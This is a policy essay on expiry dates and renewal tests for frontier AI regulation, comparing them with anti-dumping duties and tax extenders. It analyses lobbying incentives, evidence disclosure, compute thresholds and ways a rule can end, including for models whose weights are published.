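A rule that costs each of five developers $50 million a year and is worth $2 a year to each of 300 million people has annual benefits of $600 million and costs of $250 million, so it is well worth keeping. But each developer would save $250 million over five years if the rule lapsed. If a developer could raise the chance of a lapse by ten percentage points by spending $10 million on lawyers, experts and lobbyists, it would save $25 million on average, not counting the other four developers' savings.

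Someone on the public's side would also have to pay for a filing. If it cost $1 million, a person paying alone would spend all of that to protect a benefit of $10 over five years. If a million people gave a dollar each and that saved the rule, each would be $9 better off. But each would do better still by keeping the dollar and letting the others pay, which economists call a collective action problem. If nobody files, and the AI law copies the American trade rule on silence, the AI rule lapses and the country is $350 million a year worse off.

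People would also find the $2 hard to notice. If a life is valued at $10 million, $2 is the yearly value to one person of a one-in-five-million reduction in their chance of dying. A rule would achieve that if it cut the yearly chance of a catastrophe that kills 60,000 people by a tenth of a percentage point. Nobody could tell that this rule had helped them, whereas steelworkers know when their mill has closed.

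Some groups would still speak up, because nonprofits already campaign on AI rules and their donors give for reasons unrelated to their own $2. In the week the June draft came out, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a safety group, launched advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws, Roll Call reported. But a campaign group cannot see most of the developers' test results, and its donors may have moved on to another cause by the fifth year.

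Auditors might be more reliable advocates of renewal. The June draft would require large developers to pay a licensed auditor twice a year. If an audit cost $4 million, five developers would spend $40 million a year on audits. Like the domestic valve makers, the auditors would have inside knowledge and a financial reason to defend the rule, and they would be just as willing to defend it if it no longer did any good. But they would depend on developers for contracts, so they might not want to testify against a client.

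### When developers want the rule

A developer can also gain from renewal, because an accident at one company could drive customers away from all of them. If such an accident would cost each developer $20 billion in lost business, and the rule cuts the yearly chance of one by half a percentage point, the rule is worth $100 million a year to each developer. A developer that pays $50 million a year to comply would therefore support renewal, although it would prefer a rule that bound only its competitors.

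Many employees of the leading AI companies say they want the means to slow down together. On 28 July 2026, 1,134 of them signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter asking the US government to support international work on the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). The signers included Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and their number soon passed 1,200 (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI endorsed the aim, saying that AI development might one day accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it (Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*).

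The letter is a request for the ability to slow down, not for an actual slowdown, so signing it required little sacrifice from the companies. It is weak evidence of what their lawyers would argue if a specific rule were about to expire, but it does suggest that some employees would be willing witnesses. The June draft would have protected people who reported violations. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) lists a three-year limit for the draft's transparency and audit sections but none for that protection.

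In November, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposing legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators embedded in the companies, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and measures to pace the most advanced development. He wrote that Anthropic had taken first steps towards following these principles voluntarily. Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the proposals met a chilly reception outside the company.

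One reason for the suspicion is that a rule can take a smaller share of a large company's revenue than of its smaller rivals'. If complying costs $50 million a year, that is 0.1 percent of revenue for a developer with $50 billion and 10 percent for one with $500 million. If the rule also kept out a newcomer that would have cut the large developer's profits by $200 million a year, the large developer would gain $150 million a year from renewal, whether or not the rule made anyone safer. Domestic valve makers can have the same motive for defending a duty.

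David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has accused Anthropic of this, calling the November plan "regulatory capture" (regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to control), Axios reported in *AI leaders beg*. In October he said an earlier Anthropic draft bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley and damage startups, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). The draft set its threshold at 10^25 computing operations, the same number that critics of the EU's rules consider outdated.

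Constantin (2026) reported in September, in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, that Sacks would rather rely on product liability than on government approval of models. Liability eases the collective action problem, because someone who has lost $1 million has good reason to sue. But the lawsuit comes after the harm, and a developer cannot pay out more than it owns, so liability is weakest for the largest catastrophes. Sacks may not see this as a serious gap, since he told CBS News that the fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*).

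Some people who want strict regulation share his distrust of the companies. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, Noah (2026) calls Trump a fool for saying that no regulation is needed, but warns against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

Anthropic's draft bill, which leaked in October, gives only partial support to Sacks's charge. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, criticises the bill mainly for asking too little of developers. Auditors could certify themselves, and the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court before it could block a model. The department could never set standards for auditors or for what counts as a safe model. Rules that light would do little to hold back rivals. But a company can also profit from a light federal rule that stops states from passing heavier ones, and Hashim's criticisms fit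 that motive better.

According to Nathan Calvin, whom Hashim quotes, the draft would require the court to consider the harm that a blocking order would do to the developer, its users and the public, but does not tell it to consider the harm of leaving the model on the market. A renewal test that listed only the burdens of a rule would have the same defect, and developers would be best placed to document those burdens.

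Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, defended Anthropic's draft bill in a statement quoted at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Cimino said that the draft left out some of what the company wanted, that some of Amodei's ideas were too new to put into legal language, and that the power to halt a model needed a safeguard against abuse. Mowshowitz replies that a government should be able to take a dangerous model offline first and argue about it afterwards, and suspects Anthropic of putting its business interests first.

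A reviewer could not settle that dispute about motives and would not need to. The same company circulated a bill with light requirements in the autumn and published a much more demanding outline at the end of November. A developer's support for or opposition to a rule is therefore poor evidence of whether the rule is still needed. The developer's test results and incident records are much better evidence.

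### Agencies and governments

Officials have their own interest in renewal. The June draft would have authorised $100 million a year for the Commerce Department's testing centre from 2027 to 2029, plus auditors' licence fees. It would also have ended the centre's powers after three years. Staff whose jobs depended on renewal would be inclined to conclude that the danger continued. If they also wrote the formal finding, the rule might last as long as the agency wanted.

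Their political superiors might want the opposite. Basu (2026), in *Washington's AI paralysis*, describes President Trump's approach to AI as "all gas, no brakes", and Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* notes that the White House is sceptical of strict requirements on companies. If a rule needs a finding to continue, a Commerce Secretary appointed by such a president could let it lapse by not making one, without claiming that the danger had passed. American trade law partly prevents this by requiring Commerce and the ITC to carry out reviews. An AI law would need a similar duty, and should require the reviewer to publish reasons for a lapse as well as for a renewal.

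Governments also care about staying ahead of other countries. Amodei opposes a pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", and a government could use the same argument to drop a safety rule that slowed American developers. In the earlier example of a $1 billion rule against a $100 billion catastrophe, a government that valued the lost national advantage at another $4 billion would raise the threshold for renewal from 14 percent to 70 percent. It may be legitimate to count this loss, but officials can choose the figure almost freely, so the legislature should decide in advance whether they may include it.

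Control of government can also change before a rule expires. Democrats will take over both chambers of Congress in January. In *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, Stanton (2026) expects this to improve the prospects for regulation, though the White House might resist. Had Congress enacted the June draft at the end of 2026, its three-year terms would have run out at the end of 2029, under a president who has not yet been elected. According to Axios, the draft's sponsors wrote that the framework had to be "durable enough to survive changes in Congress, administrations, and political priorities", but a three-year limit with no renewal test would have exposed it to all of those changes.

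### Who wants the preemption to end

State governments would gain power if federal preemption lapsed, and they have shown little sign of waiting for Congress. Illinois enacted its law after the June draft proposed to displace it, and in October Hashim expected stronger state laws soon.

The time limit did not win over opponents of preemption. Brad Carson, the president of ARI, told Roll Call that overriding state laws would be a "generational mistake", because it would turn a floor under state AI rules into a federal ceiling while the technology was moving fast. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but said it was too weak to justify overriding the states. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours, DLA Piper reported. Trahan's office answered that the state laws would become federal standards, which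 state attorneys general could still enforce.

Developers and their allies mostly objected to other parts. NetChoice, a technology industry group, generally supported the effort but complained to Roll Call about an "aggressive auditing regime" and data-sharing that could expose trade secrets. Anthropic says it would accept preemption only as part of a very strong federal standard, and Cimino said in October that preemption should be narrow. He also said some members of Congress are reluctant to pass any AI law that does not limit state or federal regulation.

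Having the federal duties and the preemption expire together can change what developers want. For example, a company that would pay $50 million a year under the federal rules should support renewing the whole package if the state laws that returned after a lapse would cost it $80 million. It would then have a reason to give the reviewer evidence that the federal duties were useful. If the state laws would cost only $20 million, it should hope for a lapse. In either case, it would most like Congress to renew the preemption and drop the duties, which would cost it nothing. A legislature that wanted to use preemption as an inducement would have to make it harder to renew one part without the other.

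State attorneys general would have the opposite conflict. Many would want to keep the developers' duties but end the preemption, so they could give good evidence of the danger and still ask for the package to lapse.

### Lobbying before every deadline

Some scholars think that expiry dates mostly benefit lobbyists and the politicians they court. A company with a permanent tax break worth $100 million a year can stop lobbying for it once the law passes. If the tax break expires every two years, the company needs support in Congress before each deadline, and legislators can expect donations from it each time. Kysar argues that temporary laws therefore increase "rents", the money and favours that change hands between interest groups and politicians. Viswanathan (2007) makes a similar argument about American tax law, where legislators use expiry dates to get around budget limits even though they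 intend the provisions to be permanent. Because renewal is uncertain, legislators can seek money or favours in return for it.

The tax extenders are the standard example. Washington Research Council's *More on tax extenders and shakedowns* quotes a critic who describes endless fundraisers around five dozen provisions, which Congress often lets expire so it can revive them retroactively at the last minute. In Vice's *On Top of Everything, the GOP Tax Bill Is a Giveaway*, the writer Schweizer calls this cycle a "mob tax". The article also reports that the chairman of the House tax committee supported a bill that created new extenders, while his spokesman said he wanted as much permanence as possible.

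These accounts show that expiry dates create an opportunity to extract money, but they show less clearly how much of the money comes from those dates. Companies lobby over permanent laws too. A company should be willing to pay more for a lasting tax break than for one that expires in two years, and a later Congress can always threaten to repeal the lasting one. Anthropic circulated its draft bill and ARI bought its advertisements over laws that Congress had not passed. A fixed date may also help groups with little money, because they can save for it. A nonprofit with $400,000 a year cannot match the developers' lobbyists every month, but it could save for five years and spend $2 million on one review.

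Fagan and Faure (2011), in *The Role of Lawmakers, Lobbyists, and Scholars in the Normative Evaluation*, find Kysar's case convincing for tax but too broad as a case against temporary laws in general. Kysar herself, in an abstract reprinted by TaxProf Blog (2011), recommends a presumption against temporary laws but a weaker one for emergencies and experiments. Frontier AI rules have something of both, since legislators are responding to a danger that may be urgent with measures that nobody has tried for long.

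The problem is also worse for AI rules than for tax extenders because companies that benefit from an extender spend money to have it renewed, while companies restricted by an AI rule would mostly spend money to have it lapse. The public has no comparable fund to support renewal. The better-funded side would also have the easier task, because blocking a renewal is easier than passing one.

Having an agency apply a renewal test would remove some of this pressure. A donation to a senator cannot directly change a finding by an independent commission, which must give reasons based on evidence. Companies would instead have reason to lobby over who sits on the commission, how much money it has and which evidence it can demand.

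### Giving the public a voice and the reviewer the evidence

The simplest remedy for this silence would be a public advocate, an official who represents the people the rule protects. The advocate could request a renewal, see confidential evidence, question the developers' experts and challenge a lapse in court. In the example with 300 million people, an office with a budget of $10 million a year would cost each person about three cents a year, to protect a benefit of $2.

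An advocate who requested every renewal would make the request meaningless, because no rule would ever end for lack of support. The law should therefore let the advocate decline to defend a rule, provided the advocate publishes the reasons. It should also let others request renewal, because a president who wanted a rule to lapse could leave the advocate's post empty, much as the dismissals of January 2025 left the surveillance oversight board without a quorum. State attorneys general would be useful substitutes, despite their mixed motives on preemption, because they have their own staff and legal powers. The June draft would have let them receive developers' safety reports.

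An advocate with no evidence could do little more than object, so developers would also have to disclose what they know, and they should do so throughout the life of the rule. If a reviewer asks for five years of incident records only in the last months, developers may not have kept them, or may have kept them in forms that nobody can compare. The June draft would have required developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days and imminent risks within 24 hours, but its incident-reporting section would have expired along with the restrictions. Reporting duties should last longer than the rules they help to evaluate, because without later reports there would be no evidence on whether letting the rules lapse was a mistake.

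NetChoice's worry about trade secrets is fair, and some results could also help an attacker. In American trade cases, outside lawyers for one side can read the other side's confidential figures under a protective order that bars them from sharing the figures with their clients. The advocate and the reviewer could have the same access to developers' data, under similar penalties for leaks. Redactions would then keep secrets from the public and competitors, but not from the people making the decision. The weakness of relying on the public version of METR's November study was that its redactions hid information from those people too.

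Some developers might still refuse to provide data. The reviewer could then draw an adverse inference, which means assuming that the missing data would have hurt the party that withheld it. Whether the assumption is sound depends on why companies withhold data. If a developer's results are equally likely to be good or bad, and companies withhold bad results 80 percent of the time and good results 20 percent of the time, a refusal raises the probability of bad results from 50 to 80 percent. If companies withhold good results 60 percent of the time to protect trade secrets, the probability rises only to 57 percent. Secure handling of confidential data would remove that reason for refusing, so a refusal would be stronger evidence of bad results.

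An adverse inference puts pressure on a developer only if the developer dislikes the result. A company that wanted the rule renewed to burden its rivals could withhold its data so that the inference kept the rule in place for everyone. Honest companies would then suffer for its silence, as exporters do when a trade authority makes one forecast for a whole country. The reviewer should fine the company that refused and apply the inference only to it, for example by keeping its obligations in force while deciding on the other companies from their own data. The WTO's Appellate Body would not let the United States treat an exporter's silence as proof that it would dump, and an AI law should keep that limit. The reviewer could count a refusal against a developer, but would still need other evidence that the rule reduces the danger.

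## How long the term should be, and what happens when it ends

Even a reviewer with full access to developers' data needs time to learn from it, and the rule may go out of date in the meantime. So a legislature that adopts a renewal test must also decide how long each term lasts and what applies after it ends.

### Five years at twice the pace

Even the steel industry can change a lot in five years. The United States imposed its duties on hot-rolled steel in 1999, after a financial crisis cut Asian demand and sent large amounts of steel to America. By 2004, as Ikenson recounts in the Cato Institute paper, American steelmakers had merged, shed inefficient mills and made record profits during a worldwide shortage. The commissioners who later split over those duties agreed on these facts.

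AI is changing faster than it used to. At twice the earlier pace, which is METR's November estimate for Anthropic, a five-year term would cover as much progress as ten years did before. METR would not be surprised if the multiple were nearer 1.3 or 3, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), so five years could cover about 6.5 to 15 years of progress at the earlier pace.

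The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Anthropic's earlier progress may have been understated, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. For a rule that covers the whole industry, 1.4 may be the better guide, and it would make five years equivalent to seven. But the pace could also rise again. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

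### How long it takes to learn anything

A shorter term leaves less time to find out whether a rule works. In the earlier near-miss example, developers would have 20 serious incidents a year without the rule and five with it. A count of five in the first year is about 3,200 times more likely if the rule works than if it does nothing, so one year would be enough to tell.

If incidents were a tenth as common, the reviewer would expect two a year without the rule and one every two years with it. A single incident in two years would be only five times as likely if the rule works as if it doesn't, which would raise the reviewer's confidence that it works from 50 to 83 percent. Waiting five years would give a more certain answer, but much of the evidence would concern models that hardly anyone still used.

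Reviewers also need time to do the work. METR's team, equal to about two and a half full-time people, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. The same team would need more than a year to study five developers in turn. By the time it finished with the last one, the first could have made as much further progress as used to take 20 months. METR's review of Anthropic's August report covered the company's models as of 15 July but came out on 5 November, so the warning that those models might already have crossed a threshold came almost four months after the date it applied to.

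Set-up time further shortens the useful part of a term. Under the June draft, audits would have begun a year after enactment and continued twice a year, according to the Cato Institute's analysis. If reviewers had started a year before the three-year deadline, they would have had at most three audits of each developer to study. If the duties had begun only after 18 months, as most of those in the SAFE AI Act would, reviewers would have had half a year of experience to study. The term should therefore run from the day developers have to comply. For an ordinary duty, such as an audit, three years from that day would allow two years to gather evidence and one to study it.

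### Thresholds that age in both directions

A threshold based on computing power can go out of date in less than five years. California, New York and Illinois all define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Biden administration first used this number in 2023, when no model on the market had reached it, according to Maldonado's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that the first model crossed it in February 2025, and projects about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models above the EU's lower threshold of 10^25 by the end of 2028, up from about 30 in April 2025.

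A fixed threshold can also miss capable models, because developers keep finding ways to train them with less computing power. The efficiency of training methods has often doubled every 16 months, according to Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*. At that rate, after five years a developer could match a model trained with 10^26 operations using about 7.4 × 10^24, which is below even the EU's threshold.

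The state laws may already be missing some of the best models. Anthropic disclosed on 4 December that most of the Claude models it released this year, including some that advanced the frontier, used no more than 10^26 operations. California had enacted its threshold only 14 months earlier. backslashN (2026) highlighted the disclosure in the LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform*, and one reply pointed out that the company's largest models may still have used more.

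Computing power used after training causes a similar problem. A model can improve its answers by reasoning for longer or by producing many attempts and choosing among them. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) explains that a capability that would take 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass may therefore take only 10^24 in a model that does this. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) suggests a second, lower threshold, perhaps 10^24, for models trained to benefit from heavy computing when they answer.

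Another remedy is to define the threshold relative to the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning forecast that a rule covering every model within a factor of ten of that run would catch a median of 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028. This keeps the number of regulated models stable, but it could exempt dangerous ones. A model that can help someone make a pathogen does not become safer because a rival has trained a model 20 times larger. A relative threshold therefore suits duties meant for developers at the frontier, such as publishing a safety framework, while a rule against a particular danger needs a test for that danger.

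Legislators sometimes revise a definition without an expiry date to prompt them. New York amended its law in March 2026, before it took effect, to match California's wording. But the amendment removed coverage of distilled models, smaller models trained to imitate larger ones, which a computing threshold is especially likely to miss. California has also kept working on its rules, and in November it announced its next steps towards mandatory safety standards and oversight (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). However, both states acted while AI was prominent in the news, and a deadline matters most when an issue gets little attention.

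### The cost of a short life

The Cato Institute's greatest concern about the June draft was that its three-year limit would expose the testing centre and auditor licensing to "volatile political winds". The complaint is unexpected from a think tank that usually wants less regulation, but it fits the institute's preference for predictable rules over sudden orders.

The length of the term would also affect how developers plan. Suppose a company can build its own testing laboratory for $60 million and run it for $5 million a year, or buy the same tests from a contractor for $20 million a year. The laboratory becomes cheaper after four years. If the rule might end after three, the company will probably use the contractor. If Congress then renews the rule until it has lasted ten years, the company will have spent $200 million on tests that would have cost $110 million in its own laboratory.

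Public agencies have a similar problem with staff. An expert who joins a testing centre in the second year of a three-year law has only a year or so of guaranteed work, and AI companies can offer more security as well as more money. Legislators can avoid this by making the agency permanent and putting expiry dates only on the restrictions it enforces. Staff would then also have less reason to defend a useless restriction to save their jobs.

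Extending every term to ten years would also reassure investors, but it would leave outdated rules in force for much longer. A better compromise is to keep the term at about three years and decide early. If reviewers announced their decision a year before the deadline, developers would have time to build or close a laboratory, but the reviewers would miss the last year of evidence.

### Ending on a condition

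A restriction can also end when a specified event occurs, whatever the date. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed something like this for AI companies. Each would accept common limits on how capable its models could become, and would not cross a limit until it had reached a set milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. One measure of capability would be pretraining loss, or how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training.

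Such a limit would still make sense if the pace of AI doubled, whereas a fixed date would come too late. The difficulty is choosing what to measure. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, supports shared measures but warns that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss is measured in the first stage of training and does not depend on the second, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code. A developer could therefore make a model more dangerous in the second stage without crossing the limit.

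A legislature could use both methods by requiring a review after three years or when models had improved by a specified amount, whichever came first. If that amount were three years of progress at the old rate and the rate doubled, the review would come after 18 months. An independent body would have to measure the improvement, because developers could otherwise delay a review by choosing a benchmark their models had already mastered.

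### Four endings for one rule

Suppose a rule requires developers to test every new model for help with biological weapons, and to fix any serious problem before release. The rule costs $200 million a year. If it is needed, it cuts the yearly chance of a $100 billion catastrophe from 2 percent to 0.5 percent, which prevents $1.5 billion of expected damage a year. The rule's term is about to end, and for now all the models run only on their developers' servers.

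**In force during review.** Under the anti-dumping design, the rule stays in force until the reviewers decide. If they finish six months late, the public stays protected, and developers spend $100 million, which is wasted if the rule was unnecessary. The rule can lapse by mistake only if the reviewers reach the wrong conclusion. The weakness of this design is that nothing pushes them to finish on time. The EU pushes its reviewers by ending a duty if the review takes more than 15 months, but ending this rule because a report was late would endanger the public. A court order to decide by a certain date would be safer.

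Governments use safeguard measures to restrict a surge of imports that seriously injures an industry, even if there is no dumping. WTO rules cap a safeguard's total length and require governments to loosen it over time. In November 2024, for example, the United States put a four-year quota on fine denier polyester staple fiber, a synthetic fibre. The quota grows each year after the first. The USITC began a mid-term review in May 2026 and published its report on the industry on 24 November, with two years of the quota left.

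This design assumes that the need will shrink, because domestic producers can use the time to become more competitive. It also produces evidence, since each increase in the quota shows how the industry copes with more imports. Under this design, the testing rule might cover all new models in the first year, then three-quarters, half and a quarter in the next three. If protection fell in proportion to coverage, the loosening would add $2.25 billion of expected damage over the four years and save $300 million. The rule would then end even if models had become more dangerous. The design makes more sense where defenders are catching up. For example, a government could briefly limit access to a model that finds software flaws, and widen access as programmers fixed the flaws.

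Under Ikenson's proposal, which first appeared in a 2002 Cato paper, duties would always expire, and the government would observe the effects instead of forecasting them. Producers could file a petition on the day a duty ended, with evidence of injury or the threat of it, and the ITC could restore the old rate within 45 days. The Commerce Department normally takes six to twelve months to reach a preliminary dumping rate, but under this plan it would recalculate the rate after the duty was back. If a steel duty lapsed when it should have stayed, producers would lose some sales.

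For the testing rule, a 45-day gap would add about $185 million in expected damage if someone could show a threat on the first day. If the law required proof of injury, the government would have to wait for a catastrophe. The law would also have to specify what happens when the officials are evenly divided. In November the ITC's commissioners split three to three on whether lamb imports had seriously injured American producers, and the decision now goes to the President.

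Under **expiry with continued reporting**, developers would no longer have to test their models but would still have to report serious incidents. Suppose the reports cost $10 million a year, and near misses would rise from five a year to 20 if the rule was needed. The law could require a new review whenever developers reported seven or more near misses in six months. That would catch about 87 percent of mistaken lapses in the first six months, and would raise a false alarm only 1.4 percent of the time if near misses stayed at five a year. The six months would add $750 million of expected damage.

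These figures hold only if the incidents are independent and developers search for them as carefully as before. The second condition may not be met. California requires large developers to file a summary of their risk assessments every quarter even if nothing has changed, and the Reason Foundation worries that such filings will become a formality.

| Ending | What happens at the deadline | Added expected damage if the rule was needed | Cost to developers if it was needless |
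|---|---|---|---|
| In force during review | The rule continues for six months | None | $100 million |
| Hard cap | The loosened rule ends for good | $1.5 billion a year | None |
| Fast reinstatement | The rule ends and returns after 45 days | $185 million | None, unless officials restore it by mistake |
| Continued reporting | The rule ends and reports trigger a review, usually within six months | $750 million | $5 million for six months of reports |

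Fast reinstatement and continued reporting would work best together, because the reports could supply the evidence for a petition. The gap would then be the time it takes to collect the reports plus 45 days.

### When nobody can recall the model

So far the developers have kept their models on their own servers, where they can switch them off. Anthropic switched off two models in June because of the government's export order. The Cato Institute reports that the order barred only foreign nationals, but that Anthropic found it too complex to apply customer by customer and suspended access for everyone. A reinstated rule could therefore take a dangerous hosted model out of use quickly, although it could not undo harm already done with the model.

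A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot do the same, because people can copy the files and run the model on their own machines. Ansari notes that rules enforced through cloud companies do not reach these users, and that further training can remove a model's built-in safeguards. Some outside controls would remain, such as checks by laboratories that sell genetic material, but restoring the testing rule would not affect the copies.

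The expected damage from a lapse then depends on what developers release during the gap, and hardly at all on how long the gap lasts. Suppose a developer publishes dangerous weights during the 45 days, and they add 1.5 percentage points to the yearly chance of catastrophe for the next five years. The expected damage is about $7.5 billion, or 40 times the figure for a hosted model. An announced expiry date makes such a release more likely, because a developer that expects the rule to return has a strong incentive to publish before it does.

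This also changes the decision at renewal, because a government can drop a needless rule a year later but can't take back weights released during a lapse. By the earlier formula, renewing the testing rule for a year is worthwhile if the chance that it is needed exceeds its cost divided by the damage it would prevent. For hosted models, that threshold is $200 million divided by $1.5 billion, or 13 percent. If a lapse would let out weights that stay dangerous for five years, the damage rises to $7.5 billion and the threshold falls to less than 3 percent.

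Continued reporting also helps less with models that nobody can recall, because the reports would contain the least information about them. A developer can monitor what people do with a model on its own servers, but it may never hear about an incident on someone else's computer.

This argument has two limits. Keeping weights private can also do lasting harm, for instance if researchers who need to inspect a model never can. The argument also becomes much weaker once someone else has published an equally dangerous model. If a foreign company's weights are already on thousands of computers, publishing another set adds little risk.

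### Matching the ending to the rule

Emergency orders depend on facts that can change within weeks, so short terms like the FRONTIER Act's 45 and 90 days suit them. An order against a hosted model can safely lapse on its deadline if the government can issue a new one on the same facts. An order that stops a developer from publishing weights should stay in force until officials decide, and a court should be able to make them decide promptly.

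Technical thresholds should not lapse, because they define whom the law covers, and without them it would cover nobody or everybody. An agency should reset them every year, and each old threshold should apply until the new one takes effect. The agency needs the power to lower a threshold as well as raise it.

Requirements for audits, safety frameworks and routine tests of hosted models can have a real expiry date. A three-year term would suit them, provided they could be reinstated quickly if incident reports showed that the danger had returned. Legislators who worry about deadlock could instead keep these requirements in force during the review, though this would lead to some unnecessary compliance.

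Reporting duties should outlast the restrictions by at least one full term. An agency could still cut reports that nobody uses. California could let a developer file a single line each quarter if its risk assessment had not changed.

Bans on publishing dangerous model weights need the most protection against a mistaken lapse. They should stay in force during every review, and officials should renew them even if the chance they are needed is fairly low. At each review, officials should also check whether equally capable weights are already public. If they are, the ban can end, because it no longer prevents anyone from getting the capability.
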